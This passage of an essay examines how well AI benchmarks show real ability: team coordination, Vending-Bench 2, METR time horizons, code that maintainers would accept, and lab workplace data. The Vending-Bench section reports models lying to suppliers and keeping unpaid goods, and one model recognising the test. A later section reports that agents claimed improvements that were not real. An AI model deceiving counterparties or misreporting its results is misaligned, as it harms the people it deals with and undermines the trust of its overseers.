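GPT-5.4 did twice as well as the much smaller Gemma model on ordinary tasks but less than half as well at coordination. Its agents traded with one another more than any other team, so a lack of interaction doesn't explain the poor coordination. GPT-5.4 had also tied for the lead in GENSTRAT's card games, so neither individual competence nor skill against an opponent guarantees that a model can work in a team.

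Communication mattered most for coordination. When the researchers stopped Gemini's agents from sending messages, the coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, but the score on ordinary tasks only from 13.8% to 11.6%. All six teams that mixed different models coordinated worse than their members had in single-model teams, by an average of 3.3 points. Six teams is a small sample, but companies that combine agents from several vendors may have the same problem.

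The low percentages exaggerate the gap with people. The human team was three of the researchers, who knew the game, and they played one session of at most two hours. Gemini came within two points of the human team on coordination. The harness also limited the models to private notes and their last eight observations and actions. A similar memory limit cut GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than a third, so newer models with a better harness may do much better than these results from the first half of 2026.

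### A year of running a vending machine

Some failures appear only when a model has to work for a long time. The original *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending machine business to run. Each step was easy, but every model had runs that went wrong. Some models forgot their orders or misread delivery dates, and some fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

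Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible by running a vending machine. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

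| Model | Developer | Average final balance | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 | $476 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 | – |

These results are from September 2026. The best score had risen by about $822 a month and showed no obvious sign of levelling off. When the second version came out, its makers estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times what Astra made.

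Claude Fable 5.1 earned about a third as much as Astra, although they tied on one version of Artificial Analysis's index. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that its successor, Fable 5.2, almost reached the ceiling on ARC-AGI-3 but came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the scenario as a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Test awareness may have lowered its score, but Fable 5.1's poor result suggests there were other causes too.

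Because only money counts, dishonesty can also raise the score. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that it had paid its previous one about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods it hadn't paid for. Andon Labs never saw Astra lie, so a model can top the ranking honestly, but the final balance alone doesn't show whether a model was honest.

### What open-ended tests gain and lose

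A simulated business has no answer key to leak, and a model that improves can earn more. The rules can still end up in training data, as Fable 5.2's memory of the paper shows. The test also covers things that short tasks leave out, such as whether a model can recall an arrangement it made months earlier.

These evaluations are less precise, partly because repeated runs are expensive. Five runs of Astra cost about $4,000, at $810 each. Opus 5's average result over five runs was $11,182, plus or minus $2,094, so its lead over Grok 4.7 could easily be luck. Tests are also hard to repeat exactly when models search the live internet, because the search results change.

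Scoring is harder still in open-ended research, where nobody knows the best possible result. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) judges how an agent works instead of how well it does. A language model picks out the agent's claims and experiments from the record of its work, and a program checks that each quotation is genuine. A claim counts as supported only if an experiment the agent actually ran backs it up. In 119 runs, only 16–29% of the improvements agents claimed were real. But the method depends on what agents write down. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 out of 1 for its experiments on one set of tasks, and the researchers warn that models whose records omit their reasoning get low scores on this measure.

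A test can avoid the artificiality of a simulation by running in the real world. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up businesses, launch them and compete on actual profit. In early December 2026, the first eight businesses shown on its page had made 11 sales between them and lost $1,142. Many human founders also lose money at first, so these early results are weak evidence. They do show that a good score in a simulated shop doesn't guarantee a profitable business.

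### How directly these tests bear on AGI

A win over other models, like first place on a leaderboard, is weaker evidence of AGI than a high score on a good fixed test. Even superhuman play in one game is weak evidence, because a system that isn't an AGI can master a single game. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997, and specialised programs later beat top professionals at poker. In the terms of the earlier Bayesian example, $q$ is therefore high for any single game.

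A single model that learned many unrelated games from their rules and beat people at all of them would be much better evidence of AGI, particularly under Chollet's definition. Neither Game Arena nor GENSTRAT reports results for human players. ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, so it bears more directly on AGI than either, even though it is a closed test and models have now reached its top score.

Open-ended environments are closer to definitions of AGI based on paid work, because many jobs require people to cooperate, negotiate and keep a plan going for months. Vending-Bench 2 tests more of this than puzzles do. But nobody has published how much an ordinary shopkeeper would earn in the same simulation, so $15,515 could be better or worse than human performance. Having a few dozen people run the simulated machine with the same tools would make the result far more informative, though each person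 would need weeks to play through 3,000 messages.

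## Evidence from work outside benchmarks

A simulated shop is still a test, but if benchmark scores reflect the abilities that definitions of AGI describe, models with high scores should also do well at work that people need done. METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face incident, tries to connect benchmark scores to this work by expressing AI ability in terms of how long tasks take people.

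### METR's time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposed the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can keep working, and a model with a ten-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that would take a person ten hours.

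Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the estimate for an earlier set of about 230 tasks. Skilled people do a task under timed conditions, and METR averages the successful times. If nobody has succeeded or tried, a researcher estimates the time instead. Each model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and either passes or fails. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

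$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

and finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the results. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate $p$ is

$$h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR's March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of roughly 0.6. The table uses that slope with Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and an illustrative 27-hour horizon.

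| Success rate required | 50% horizon of 12 hours | 50% horizon of 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 12 minutes |

The bottom row is the least reliable, because models sometimes fail very easy tasks and the curve fits those failures badly. But the table shows why "AI can do 27-hour tasks" is a poor summary for an employer who needs the work to be right nearly every time.

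### How firm the horizon is

The choice of tasks matters most. METR's confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to double it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest time horizon at about a work week. With intervals this wide, estimates of 27 hours and 40 hours hardly conflict.

In the March analysis, leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. The model's 50% horizon would also have fallen, to nine hours, if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, because better results on short tasks would have made the fitted curve steeper.

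The human times are also uncertain. METR found that only 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, and correcting for that might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%. But METR's times come only from people who succeeded, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

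The doubling time is steadier. It changed by less than 10% in each of ErnestScribbler's variations, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor does not affect their growth rate. It is more sensitive to changes in the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 after an update to the task set, though both figures have wide uncertainty.

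Doublings of the time horizon aren't equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. This makes some of the early growth less impressive but doesn't undermine the recent growth, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

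### Why METR finds measurement harder

METR's tasks have been saturating, like other benchmarks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and the newest models could soon do all but a few tasks in even the expanded set. With few failures to fit, the time horizon estimate depends more on statistical assumptions.

Longer tasks would help, but researchers would have to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. By the time that work was finished, the best horizon might have doubled again at the current rate.

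Besides long tasks, models can struggle with work that has no answer key, which METR included in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimisation.

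METR's researchers may be strict judges, and a few evaluations designed by outside experts would show how strict they are. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are difficult to score. Still, the weakness resembles GPT-6.2 Astra's near-chance result at choosing between research proposals. A plausible cause is that developers can train a model by trial and error most easily when a program can check the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy, and warned that this faster progress may not extend to other work.

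### Code that a maintainer would accept

Even in programming, an automatic check can miss what a user cares about. A project's maintainers have to keep working with the code after it passes the tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

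If that rate held for a model that passed 80% of the tests, maintainers would accept about 40% of its attempts. The comparison needs a human baseline, though, because maintainers also send back plenty of working code written by people. A rejected change may need only ten minutes of tidying.

Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built a benchmark to test whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's code. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that correct code is now the minimum and that whether a maintainer would merge it is the useful question. In version 1.1, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent gets a real project and one issue to fix. The benchmark checks the result with hidden tests and a list of criteria, written by maintainers, that covers correctness, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

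Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison. The same model scored 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. Learning an unfamiliar game quickly evidently doesn't guarantee code that a maintainer would accept. The two percentages aren't on a common scale, however, so the size of the gap between them isn't meaningful. FrontierCode also leaves out much of a programmer's job, such as deciding which issue to fix or arguing with the maintainer about it.

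### Tests made from paid jobs

Two benchmarks from 2025 take their tasks from a wider range of occupations. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one by an experienced professional, without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, including animation and architectural design. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

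Experts rated GPT-5's work as good as or better than the professional's in about 40% of GDPval comparisons, but GPT-5 completed fewer than 2% of the Remote Labor Index projects acceptably. These scores are more than a year old and are weak evidence about current models. The size of the gap is still instructive because both tests are presented as representing economically valuable work.

Much of the difference between the two tests' results probably comes from how the designers chose the jobs. A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours on average, and the model gets clear instructions and the necessary files. The freelance projects averaged about 29 hours and often required video, 3D models or other formats that language models of the time handled badly. Neither test includes jobs that someone has to do in person. Anyone who claims that a system does better than people at most economically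 valuable work therefore has to say how they sampled the work.

### Proofs of open problems

The answer to an unsolved problem can't leak. The clearest example is the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed, and generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it. Memorised answers, faulty test items and a manipulated grader can't explain this result.

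This proof is better evidence of depth than any benchmark score. In early 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues could say that AI's solutions to open problems mostly recombined known techniques. Even if that were true of this proof, no human expert had found the right combination. The proof also supports the mathematics benchmarks. AI systems were proving new theorems in the same period that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so that score is less likely to reflect only skill at exam-like problems.

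A proof is much weaker evidence of breadth, partly because the system has to succeed only once. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that for some achievements, such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero is transformative. A system that got the accounts right 1% of the time would be useless for bookkeeping. But if a system finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts and can recognise a valid proof, its chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or 95%.

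People also hear about the famous problems that AI solves but rarely about the ones it fails to solve, so a list of successes doesn't show how often it succeeds. The system that produced a proof may also differ from the one on sale, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A proof therefore doesn't make a public model's benchmark scores evidence of AGI, but it does make it very hard to explain those scores by claiming that AI can only reproduce what it has read.

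### Agents at work inside OpenAI

AI laboratories are the most closely documented workplaces for AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model.

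In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examined where the company's agents do well and badly. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

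A 46% success rate at two to four hours is far from METR's 50% at 27 hours. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such gaps prove the well-known forecasts are badly misleading. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those for the same models at work inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

The essay's larger ratios call for caution. One compares a reconstructed horizon of 26.7 hours with figures that work out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. But METR's longest *measured* horizon is about 27 hours at 50% success, so it should be much shorter at 80%. With the slope used in the table above, the 80% horizon would be 2.7 hours, or about 13 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133.

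Impossible tasks could account for much of the rest, an objection Naam also discusses. If 15% of real requests fail whatever the model does, because the idea was wrong or the researcher changed course, the model has to succeed at 94% of the feasible ones to reach 80% overall. With the same slope, this would cut the 80% horizon from 2.7 hours to 16 minutes, close to OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Under the same assumption, the 50% horizon falls only from 27 hours to 15, which can't explain why OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours. Some of that gap may come from differences in models or in how each organisation estimates the time a human would need. The most likely explanation for most of it is that real research tasks are messier than METR's, with unclear goals, unfamiliar code and no program to confirm the work is finished.

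### Human involvement at Google and Anthropic

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) similarly finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though it says that parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75% of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes that are largely AI-written rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet about 88% of changes needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

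If the 91% and the 88% describe the same changes, at least 79% of changes were both largely written by AI and dependent on a person. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a bad measure of how autonomous the AI is. The 88% is also an imperfect measure of what the AI can't do. Engineers may step in because company policy requires it or because they would like the code done differently, and human programmers also get repeated advice from colleagues.

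Writing code faster may not speed up research much. If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only $1/(0.7 + 0.03) \approx 1.37$ times as fast. Experiments still need computers and time to run, and someone has to decide which to try.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026). His remarks and the October report could both be true, despite the apparent reversal, because AI can contribute a lot to each new model without speeding up progress overall if the remaining problems are also getting harder. The October report is better evidence about the rate of progress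 because it rests on measurements, while an executive in an interview has reasons to sound optimistic.

METR found that Anthropic's progress on an index of benchmark scores had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025. It thought AI had probably driven much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Because the 1.9 figure comes from benchmark scores, it can't independently confirm that benchmark gains reflect useful work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 for the broader estimate and sees no sign of bottlenecks. Naam says Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't check it.

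### The limits of field evidence

Workplace records arrive slowly. OpenAI's November figures run only to October, and a study of how well AI handles a year-long project takes a year, during which several new models will come out.

Success rates also depend on which tasks people delegate. Researchers give agents tasks they expect the agents to complete, which raises the success rate. As agents improve, researchers delegate harder tasks, so the rate can stay flat while ability grows. This could make progress inside a company look slower than it is, even among tasks of the same length.

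Human help makes the results even harder to interpret. When an engineer corrects an agent three times and the code then works, the record shows a success, but not what the agent would have produced alone or how long the engineer would have taken without it. Randomly assigning comparable projects to people, to agents and to both together would separate these effects, but the laboratories' figures come from ordinary use. They also come mostly from software and AI research, where AI is unusually strong, so they provide little evidence about most paid work.

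Even so, the results that conflict with saturated scores follow a pattern. AI does best, on tests and in real use, when a program or formal proof can show whether the work is correct. It does worse when someone has to judge whether code is fit to keep, an experiment is worth running or an evaluation would be useful. Benchmark designers need to score thousands of answers cheaply, which Naam argues biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. A suite of such tasks can saturate while the hardest work to grade remains largely untested.
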